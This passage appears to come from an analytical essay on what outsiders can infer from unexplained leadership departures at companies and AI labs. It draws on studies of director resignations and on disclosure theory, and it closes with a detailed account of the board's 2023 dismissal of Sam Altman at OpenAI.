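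An outsider who sees an unexplained exit needs to reason in the opposite direction, from the exit to the chance of an investigation. Even a large rise in departures at investigated companies might not change that chance much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the SEC is secretly investigating 100 of 2,000 companies. In a year, 15% of the chief executives at those companies leave, compared with 10% elsewhere:

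exits at investigated companies = 100 × 15% = 15

exits at other companies = 1,900 × 10% = 190

share of exits with a hidden investigation = 15 ÷ (15 + 190) ≈ 7%

In this example an investigation raises the departure rate by half, but learning of a departure raises the probability of an investigation only from 5% to about 7%. Some SEC inquiries also end without a finding of wrongdoing, so an undisclosed investigation does not prove that an offence took place.

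### What outside directors say when they resign

Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for it. They see internal information, have a reputation to lose and can usually leave without giving up their main job. The SEC's rule on disclosing disagreements also applies to them, so their exits offer some evidence of whether requiring explanations produces them.

A vague announcement rarely hides a forced exit or an investigation. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) covers 54,404 Form 8-K notices that S&P 500 companies filed between 2016 and 2024. Companies reported a disagreement in only four of the 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. The press had often exposed the conflict before the company filed, so even these notices gave investors little new information.

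Two cases show what departure notices can omit. Meta reported no disagreement when the investor Peter Thiel left its board, but later reports described his frustration with the company's metaverse plans, which he had raised at a board meeting before leaving. Dave Morton quit as Tesla's chief accounting officer after less than a month and said he had no concerns about the company's leadership or financial reporting. Journalists later reported that executives, including Elon Musk, had given little attention to his worries about taking Tesla private.

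The figure of four in 3,825 slightly understates how often companies disclose disagreements, because they have to describe a disagreement only when a director leaves, and the total also includes executives such as Morton, whose departures they need only report. Many of the resignations must also have been amicable, but a 2009 survey suggests that many were not. Of directors who had resigned from a board or planned to, 26% gave worries about personal liability and reputation as a reason. Such worries are not the same as a disagreement over policy, but they were far more common than the 0.1% rate of disclosed disagreements.

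Directors have their own reasons to keep announcements bland. Eckstein and Granov write that those who protest become known as troublemakers and find it harder to get another board seat. The few who go public may not be typical. Dewally and Peck examined 52 directors who announced their own resignations. Half openly criticised the company. The other half mostly said that they were busy, and their companies' performance showed some weakness.

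Broader data also link harmless-sounding reasons to weak companies. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* that when a director resigned and gave an ambiguous reason, an uncheckable one or none, the company tended to perform poorly both before and after the exit. Directors with stronger reputations were more likely to resign, as were those whose companies were about to do badly. The published version, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (2021), adds that investors reacted negatively but not strongly enough, probably because the stated reasons sounded harmless. This suggests that investors are, if anything, too trusting of bland explanations.

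### What happened to the companies afterwards

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, ignored the stated reasons for departures. They compared companies' successive annual lists of directors between 1999 and 2010 and found 7,154 departures of independent directors. Many of these were routine retirements at around 70, so the researchers needed a way to identify the surprising ones.

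The researchers built a statistical model of how long directors stay, using personal facts, such as age, other jobs and attendance at meetings, and company facts, such as recent performance and whether the chief executive had just left. They classed a departure as a surprise if the model had put the director's chance of staying another year above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises by this definition. They then looked at what happened to the companies over the next 12 months.

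| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Shares have an extremely bad month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Departures that the model had predicted were not followed by such problems. Outsiders can therefore infer nothing about these risks when a director leaves on schedule at 72, but they can infer a little when one leaves unexpectedly at 55.

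After a surprise departure, the chance of some bad event rose only slightly, from about 19% to about 22%, so nearly four in five of these companies got through the year without one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, compared with 3 for the locked door in the café example. A restatement became about a quarter more likely, which amounts to four more cases per thousand companies.

Companies might get into trouble after a director resigns because the director expected it and left, or because the company lost a good director. To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 124 directors who died in office. A death removes a director as suddenly as a resignation, but it is not a response to expected trouble. If losing a director caused the trouble, companies should also have suffered after these deaths. The researchers found no significant deterioration, and concluded that directors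 more probably leave because they foresee problems.

That is the more plausible account, but 124 deaths is a small sample. At the average rate, about 23 of those companies would have had a bad event within the year anyway. An increase of three percentage points would have added about four more, and chance alone could produce a difference that size. So the test can rule out a large effect of losing a director more confidently than a small one.

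The model also measured how surprising a departure was, not how well it was explained. Some surprising departures came with a good explanation, and some predictable ones came with none. Outsiders have to rely on Bar-Hava and colleagues for evidence on the explanations, and their results point in the same direction.

### Forced, troubled and unsafe

A high push-out score is evidence that a leader was forced out. The studies of directors and investigations examined whether the company had financial or legal problems. Neither measures safety conditions. The researchers did not count safety staff, ask who could stop a product launch or check whether a company had hidden its test results.

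Whether an exit was forced, whether the company is in trouble and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and an outsider can go wrong by inferring one answer from another. If a lab's board dismissed a chief executive for skipping safety tests, and said so, the exit would score 10, but the public might be safer for it. If a 64-year-old head of safety retired with six months' notice and warm praise from the board, after quietly losing the power to delay releases, the exit would score close to zero. The lab's safety conditions would still have got worse, even if its accounts were in order and it faced no lawsuit or investigation.

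The kind of trouble these studies record can overlap with safety problems, since executives who hide losses from shareholders may also hide test results from regulators. But that is a guess about character that the data do not test. In the 30 misconduct cases for which exechange gives a type, the types listed include relationships with employees, disrespectful behaviour, breaches of duty to the company, bribery and tax fraud, but not concealing a dangerous product.

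## When silence is bad news and when it is not

Nearly a third of the chief-executive departures that exechange counted came with no stated reason. According to a well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, that share should be close to zero. Outsiders assume the worst of companies that stay silent, so all but those with the worst reasons should explain. This is the best argument for treating an unexplained departure as a bad sign, but it holds only under conditions that frontier labs seldom meet.

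### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may label the box or leave it blank but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. Buyers should conclude that a blank box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, a box marked "at least six" must hold exactly six.

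Suppose outsiders would give each lab a safety rating from 0 to 100 if they knew the truth about its leader's departure, and that all ratings are equally common. Each lab can prove its rating without any drawback and wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. Outsiders who have not yet considered the lab's motives expect a silent lab to have the average rating, 50. Every lab above 50 then gains by speaking, so only labs between 0 and 50 stay silent, and their average is 25. Labs between 25 and 50 now gain by speaking too, which lowers the expected rating of a silent lab to 12.5. The same reasoning lowers it to 6.25, and after three more rounds it is below 1.

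The process can stop only when the lab at the cutoff gains nothing by speaking. If labs rated below t stay silent, their average rating is t/2, so a lab rated t gains by speaking unless t is zero. Outsiders and labs can work through all the rounds in their heads before anyone makes an announcement, so the process need not take any time.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but not misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to tell everything. Milgrom noted that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must in effect be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

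He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. Departure announcements are also short, so an outsider who reads two flattering facts in one can reasonably suppose that the omitted facts are less flattering, but cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

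### Senders who cannot speak

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information to give, and investors cannot distinguish them from managers who are hiding something. A lab usually knows why its leader left, but if a contract or court case prevents it from saying so, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a lab that prefers not to, so the same mathematics applies.

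Take 200 labs with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and suppose that half of them cannot speak, whatever their rating. Outsiders again begin by expecting 50 from the silent. Of the 100 labs that can speak, the 50 with ratings above 50 do so. The silent group now consists of 100 labs that cannot speak, with an average of 50, and 50 that choose not to, with an average of 25:

(100 × 50 + 50 × 25) ÷ 150 ≈ 41.7

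Labs that can speak and have ratings between 41.7 and 50 now also speak. The silent group's average falls to about 41.4 and then stops, because the labs that cannot speak keep it from falling further.

To find the exact stopping point, let t again be the cutoff below which labs that could speak choose not to. There are t such labs, with an average of t/2. At the cutoff, a lab does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so t must equal the average of everyone who is silent:

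t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) ÷ (100 + t)

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

Jung and Kwon derived the general version in 1988. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, write it in this form, with a few symbols changed here:

(1 − q)/q × (m − t) = H(t)

Here q is the share of senders who can speak and m is the average quality of all senders. H(t) is the average amount by which quality falls short of t, counting anyone above t as zero. With ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, m is 50 and H(t) is t²/200. Setting q to one half gives the same equation as before. Other values of q give the following results.

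| Share of labs that cannot speak | Expected rating of a silent lab | Share of silent labs that could have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Even a few labs that cannot speak do a lot to protect those that choose not to. If one lab in ten cannot speak, a silent lab's expected rating is 24, even though most silent labs are hiding something. If half cannot speak, a silent lab's expected rating is only about 9 points below the average for all labs, and roughly seven in ten silent labs had no choice.

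Outsiders worried about safety may care less about the average than about the chance that a lab is among the worst. In the example with 200 labs, all 20 labs with ratings below 10 are silent, as are about 121 others. Silence therefore raises the probability of a rating below 10 from 10% to about 14%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5. Under full unravelling, silence would make such a rating certain.

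These results hold only if outsiders know what share of labs cannot speak. Dye assumed that investors know it, and Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that he did not explain how they learned it. Nobody publishes the figure for frontier labs. An outsider who thinks it could be anything from 10% to 90% can't say whether silence is worth 24 or 49.

### When an explanation is costly

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia offered a different reason for silence, that disclosure itself may have a cost. His later survey, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), treats research on managers' discretion over disclosure as a separate category.

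Suppose labs' ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every lab can explain a departure but loses the equivalent of 10 rating points by doing so. A lab will speak only if its rating minus 10 is higher than the rating outsiders expect of silent labs. If labs rated below t stay silent, outsiders expect t/2, so the cutoff is where t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Labs rated below 20 say nothing, and outsiders correctly expect an average rating of 10 from them. Doubling the loss to 20 points doubles both figures. At a loss of 50 points, no lab speaks and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

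A company that explains a departure can be sued for defamation, as Barnes & Noble was. A lab might also have to reveal something about an unreleased model, which would help its rivals.

If explaining lost a lab 40 points, silent labs would average 40, almost the same as when half of all labs cannot speak. But every lab above 80 explains when that loss is the only obstacle, while half of them stay silent when half of all labs cannot speak. So an outsider who learns that a lab was free to explain a departure, at some loss to itself, can rule out the most reassuring explanations, but not if they learn that a court order prevented the lab from speaking.

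In the example, explaining a leadership change is also equally risky for every lab. This is unrealistic, since accusing someone of misconduct is riskier than announcing a retirement. If awkward explanations are riskier to give, labs that have one will stay silent more often, and silence is worse news than the example implies.

### Readers who expect too little harm

Dye and Verrecchia both assumed that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked both players what they expected.

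Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information. Senders seem to have understood this. On average, they predicted receivers' actions accurately, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

A variation on the rating example shows why this keeps people quiet. Suppose every lab can speak for free, but half of all outsiders ignore the lab's motives and continue to expect 50 from a silent one. The other half correctly expect t/2. A lab at the cutoff then compares its own rating with the average of the two opinions:

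t = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2

In the solution, labs rated below about 33 stay silent. Their true average is about 17, but half of the outsiders still believe it is 50. These labs therefore benefit from silence, even though nothing prevents them from speaking and speaking itself carries no penalty.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Outsiders who follow AI labs seldom get such feedback either, since even a lawsuit may leave the reason for a dismissal in dispute, as it did at Barnes & Noble. Bar-Hava and colleagues found that investors reacted too weakly to bland explanations from resigning directors, which is some evidence of excess trust in real markets. Share prices do fall on average after an unexplained dismissal, but they may not fall far enough.

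### Readers who distrust people for not answering

Seven other experiments, reported by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), seem to show the reverse. The first asked 126 people to choose between two possible dates based on their answers to a questionnaire. One had answered "frequently" to embarrassing questions, including whether they had ever neglected to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease, while the other had ticked "choose not to answer". According to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016), 64% preferred the person who admitted the behaviour.

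This is harsher than the unravelling argument supports. Even someone who assumes the worst about the person who did not answer should regard the two as equally bad, and any doubt should favour the one who did not answer. A split this uneven would be rare if the 126 participants had been choosing at random. John told the newspaper that she had repeated the study several times because the result surprised her.

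Two further experiments added a third possible date, some of whose answers were missing because of a supposed computer fault. Participants were most interested in the person who had answered everything and least interested in the one who had declined to answer, so they did distinguish between refusing to answer and being unable to. But they could see from the questionnaire why an answer was missing, whereas outsiders who read that a lab's head of safety has left usually can't tell whether the people involved are unwilling to explain or unable to.

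In a test about hiring, two candidates were asked for the lowest grade they had ever received in a final exam. One wrote F and the other declined to answer. Participants chose the candidate with the F 89% of the time. Yet when asked to guess both candidates' lowest grades, they guessed a higher grade for the one who had declined. In Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John said that participants also rated that candidate as less trustworthy. They were judging the candidate's character rather than assuming that the hidden grade was terrible.

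This distrust also affected what people did with money. In another experiment, one player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner could return some of it. Players sent less when they knew that the partner had not answered personal questions, so they got less back. But the researchers had chosen at random which partners would answer, so a partner's silence gave players no information about whether the partner was trustworthy.

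People also misjudge how their own silence will look. When the researchers told participants playing job applicants to imagine that they occasionally smoked marijuana, 70% chose not to answer a question about drug use. Participants playing employers were more interested in applicants who admitted using drugs than in those who didn't answer. A lab's communications staff could make the same mistake if they consider only how awkward an explanation would sound and forget that outsiders will also judge the lab for giving none.

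### Why both results can be true

Jin and colleagues studied what receivers believed about hidden information and found that many were too optimistic, whereas participants in the dating and hiring experiments judged the person hiding it. Someone can think that an unstated exam grade was probably a C, when it was a D, and still reject the candidate for not answering.

Unravelling requires people to assume the worst about hidden facts, and participants in the hiring experiment did not. This does not by itself show that people are too trusting about such facts. F was the lowest possible grade, so almost any guess about the other candidate's grade would be higher, and a careful reader would allow for people who decline to disclose because they value their privacy.

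John told the Harvard Gazette that people penalize silence when they expect an answer, as they do after asking a direct question. Interviewers who never ask about drugs won't notice that an applicant hasn't mentioned them. Outsiders may therefore overlook a missing reason in a routine press release but react strongly when a journalist asks whether a departure concerned safety and the lab declines to comment, even though the lab has disclosed equally little in both cases.

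People assessing a lab may too readily conclude that an evasive company is hiding something dangerous. If the lab was free to answer, it may be fair to call it evasive, and candour is one part of safety conditions. But evasiveness is much weaker evidence about the other parts, such as whether the lab tested its latest model properly.

### Where the theory fails at an AI lab

Outsiders usually can't verify why someone resigned. Grossman contrasted checkable statements, such as the weight of a diamond, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A lab's assurance that a departure "had nothing to do with safety" is closer to the boast. Joshua Achiam said that he left OpenAI for no specific reason, but he would have said much the same if he had a reason and wanted to keep it private. When nobody can check an explanation, a lab with a good one can't show that it differs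 from a lab with a bad one, so outsiders learn little from either a statement or silence.

Grossman proposed warranties for qualities that buyers can't check. A carmaker that can't prove how well it built a car can still promise to pay if the car breaks down. A lab can't offer a comparable guarantee about a former employee's motives, but it can state who took over that person's power to delay a release, which outsiders are more likely to be able to check later.

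The theory also has a single sender, whereas both the lab and the person who left know the reason for a departure. Suppose the lab wants outsiders to believe the highest possible rating and the leaver wants them to believe the lowest. Each can prove the truth when free to speak, and whether they are free does not depend on the rating. The same method as before then gives these results:

| Who is free to speak | Expected rating if both are silent |
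|---|---|
| The lab always, the leaver never | 0 |
| The lab half the time, the leaver never | 41 |
| Each half the time, independently | 50 |
| The leaver half the time, the lab never | 59 |

If the lab and the leaver are equally likely to be free to speak, their joint silence is neutral, because the lab would have revealed good news as often as the leaver would have revealed bad news. Silencing only the leaver lowers the figure from 50 to 41, because the bad cases that leavers would have made public now stay in the silent group. A contract that forbids a departing employee to criticise the lab therefore makes silence worse news for outsiders who know about the contract, while those who don't will take the leaver's silence as reassurance.

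Few people who leave want to do as much damage as possible, partly because many will need another job. The reason for a departure can also reflect well on the lab and badly on the person, as when a board removes someone for bullying. The two may then agree to say nothing because each would be hurt by part of the story. Such an agreement could hide almost any reason, whether good or bad for the lab.

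Lawyers may forbid either party to speak. Dye's model assumes that a sender's inability to speak has nothing to do with the quality of the news, but legal restrictions are probably more common when something has gone wrong, because investigations and threatened lawsuits produce them. Suppose that lawyers silence 70% of labs with ratings below 50 and 30% of those above, so that half of all labs still cannot speak. The expected rating of a silent lab, if the leaver never speaks, then falls from 41 to 36. A lab that truthfully says "we cannot comment for legal reasons" is not simply choosing silence, but the legal reasons may themselves be a bad sign.

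Finally, unravelling requires everyone to agree on which news is good. All of Grossman's buyers want more apples, but investors may dislike a dismissal that makes the public safer. A lab trying to please investors could withhold the reason, and outsiders concerned about safety would then be wrong to assume the worst.

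## OpenAI, November 2023: the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, and gave a reason that nobody outside the company could check. OpenAI (2023) wrote that a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors did not say what Altman had misstated or concealed, or on what subject. They thanked him for his contributions, appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and predicted a "seamless transition".

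Four board members decided to dismiss Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. The board oversaw a non-profit that controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The non-profit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most things, benefits all of humanity. This was supposed to come before investors' returns.

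### Five days

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had fired him. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026) retells the scene from *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book for which the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people. Most of the dates below come from Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) and from *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

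| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | The four directors sign a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday, November 17 | They tell Altman and publish the announcement |
| Sunday, November 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch |
| Monday, November 20 | Most of the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, threaten to leave for Microsoft |
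| Tuesday, November 21 | The board agrees to reinstate Altman |

When the board dismissed Altman, it also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman but said that he would keep his job. Brockman quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not dismissed Altman over malfeasance or over the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, but gave no details of it. Lightcap had talked to the directors but was not one of them, so staff got his explanation second-hand.

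Investors seem to have learned little more. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sided with Altman and offered to hire every OpenAI employee. On Sunday the board issued a second statement, which Field quotes, blaming Altman's "lack of transparency" for undermining its ability to supervise the company, but it still gave no example.

Accounts of what Murati heard conflict. In the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. But in testimony that a court heard in 2026, she said she had pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She may have heard the reasons and found them too weak. She almost certainly knew of examples, because she had supplied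 many herself.

Shear wrote on X on Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. During his two days in charge, he also threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, so they had apparently given him a reason for the dismissal but no proof.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati's name came first. The employees objected to how the board had dismissed Altman and to its replacement of Murati. They could not dispute the facts behind the dismissal, because the board had not given them any.

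### What outsiders guessed

Some people suspected that a dangerous technical advance had led to the dismissal. On November 22 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that OpenAI researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The project was called Q*. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described the letter as one grievance among several.

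Later evidence offers little support for this guess. Press accounts of the trial testimony by Toner, McCauley and Sutskever mention no such discovery. In an October 2025 deposition (an interview under oath before trial), Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. An advance in the autumn of 2023 therefore cannot have started the effort, although it might have affected the timing. But Sutskever gave a different reason for the timing in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, saying he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after a run of departures from the board.

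Other people suspected D'Angelo of a conflict of interest. Quora ran a chatbot service called Poe, and on November 6 OpenAI had launched customisable chatbots that competed with it. D'Angelo did play a part in the dismissal, since Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo who had asked him to write up the case against Altman. But three directors with no stake in Quora also signed the dismissal. By Sunday, Altman was texting Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration" for what came next, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four signatories who remained a director afterwards. These facts don't rule out a selfish motive, but they make it harder to believe that Poe explains the vote.

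OpenAI's lawyers raised another possible conflict when they questioned Sutskever. Toner had past ties to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation associated with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her from the board. Outsiders could reasonably wonder whether Toner voted to dismiss Altman to stop him from removing her.

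Sutskever also recalled that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said Toner was the most supportive, but he did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks were very brief, and they are weak evidence of why the board dismissed Altman, because a board that had just removed its chief executive would have had reason to look for new leaders anyway.

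Altman was not dismissed for financial wrongdoing in the usual sense, though that was another obvious guess. Nobody has shown that money was missing, and WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, found that the decision did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. However, Field lists Altman's ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund among the subjects on which he had allegedly lied to directors or left something out. The complaint was that he had not told them about the stake.

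A dispute over safety seemed plausible because Sutskever co-led a team studying how to keep very capable AI under human control. Lightcap, Shear and WilmerHale all rejected this explanation in some form, but safety reviews come up repeatedly in later accounts of what Altman supposedly misrepresented.

The least dramatic guess, that the directors thought Altman had been dishonest with them, was also the most accurate. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. An outsider who took the statement literally on November 17 would have been closer to the truth than one who looked for a secret catastrophe. But they still wouldn't have known whether Altman had actually been dishonest, or about what.

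### What the review found

Altman returned with a new board. The new board appointed two of its members, Bret Taylor (a software executive) and Larry Summers (a former US Treasury secretary), to oversee an investigation. According to OpenAI (2023), they interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, about a page long, of WilmerHale's report on the dismissal. It did not release the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous board. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It also found that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that they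 had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

The summary therefore replaced one vague reason with another. Outsiders now knew that a law firm had examined the alleged dishonesty, but not which statements it had checked or whether it had found them false. They could not tell from the summary whether the board had lost trust in Altman because he had been dishonest or because it had misunderstood him.

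The inquiry's scope is also in dispute. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. According to *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's blog commentary on the article, they reported that Taylor and Summers had limited the inquiry to possible crimes and had not produced the wider examination of Altman's conduct that the former directors expected. WilmerHale's published summary describes a broader inquiry that covered management and governance issues, and only the unpublished material could settle which description is right. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter called that an outright lie.

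Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to defend the inquiry, testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too removed from the process to judge it.

### The directors' evidence

In her first interview, in December 2023, Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported. She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

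In a podcast in May 2024, after the review of Altman's dismissal had ended, former director Helen Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She said the board had taken so long to act because Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each episode (Fortune, 2024).

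Taylor and Summers rejected Toner's version in a reply in *The Economist* that month. They said that the review had found no safety concern that required replacing Altman, and that he had been forthcoming with them. They also pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for months. This is a fair defence of not asking the board for permission, but a weaker one of not telling the board at all. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and has four children with him. However, her testimony agrees with Toner's account on this point.

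Before the dismissal, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo making the case against Altman. It opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

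Much of the memo relied on Murati. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her. He also repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor where Altman had been president, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He named several possible witnesses in the memo but did not know of any board member who had spoken to them. He said that, in hindsight, he saw second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

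An outsider counting Altman's accusers should allow for overlap between their accounts. Suppose one witness's account has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of Altman having deceived people. A second account of the same strength, based on different events that the second witness saw personally, would raise the combined ratio to 16. If the second witness only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 4. Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints overlap so much that together they are much weaker evidence than two independent accounts.

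But Sutskever did have some first-hand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner and McCauley could also judge for themselves what Altman had told them at board meetings. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner describing "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

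People had made similar complaints about Altman before the four directors dismissed him. Hao reports that after OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of a team led by Dario Amodei thought Microsoft had received more access to the company's technology than Altman had told them. Amodei's notes, which Farrow and Marantz obtained, describe Altman denying that the deal contained a particular clause until Amodei read it aloud. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic, but he reached his view before he left OpenAI to co-found it.

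### Altman's defence

Altman disputes the accusation. At the trial he said he had not tried to deceive the board, according to California Insider, and that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Daily Journal reported that he also questioned whether a lack of candour was "the full reason" for his dismissal, because the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. Murati's texts show that he made the same point at the time, asking why the board had been saying all weekend that it wanted him back.

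That is a reasonable objection, but directors who still distrust a chief executive might ask him back because his absence is destroying the company. Sutskever testified that he reversed his position and signed the letter supporting Altman to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He did not say that he had stopped believing what he wrote in the memo.

Even Altman's critics acknowledge that the process was unfair to him. Nobody showed him the accusations or let him answer them before the vote. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the memos contained no "smoking gun" and that many of the episodes, such as offering two people the same job, would seem minor on their own. A chief executive who often changes his mind or avoids disappointing people might produce a similar record without intending to deceive anyone.

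Several of Altman's accusers also have their own interests. Murati and Sutskever each left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competing company. But Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose money by damaging it.

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to make money. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023.

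### Whether the reason concerned safety

WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Directors might have no concerns about any product on sale and still believe that they cannot supervise safety, because they do not trust what the chief executive tells them about it.

Suppose that one in five new models skips a required safety review (an invented figure). A chief executive who reports accurately tells the board which ones. If he instead tells the board that every model passed, he gives the same assurance whether or not the review took place, so it provides no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). For each model, the directors still face a 20% chance that nobody completed the review. The models might all turn out to be harmless, but the board could not know that beforehand.

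Witnesses and reporters have described three such episodes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's most capable model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

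Farrow and Marantz reported a second episode, in which Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Microsoft made the release, so the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board.

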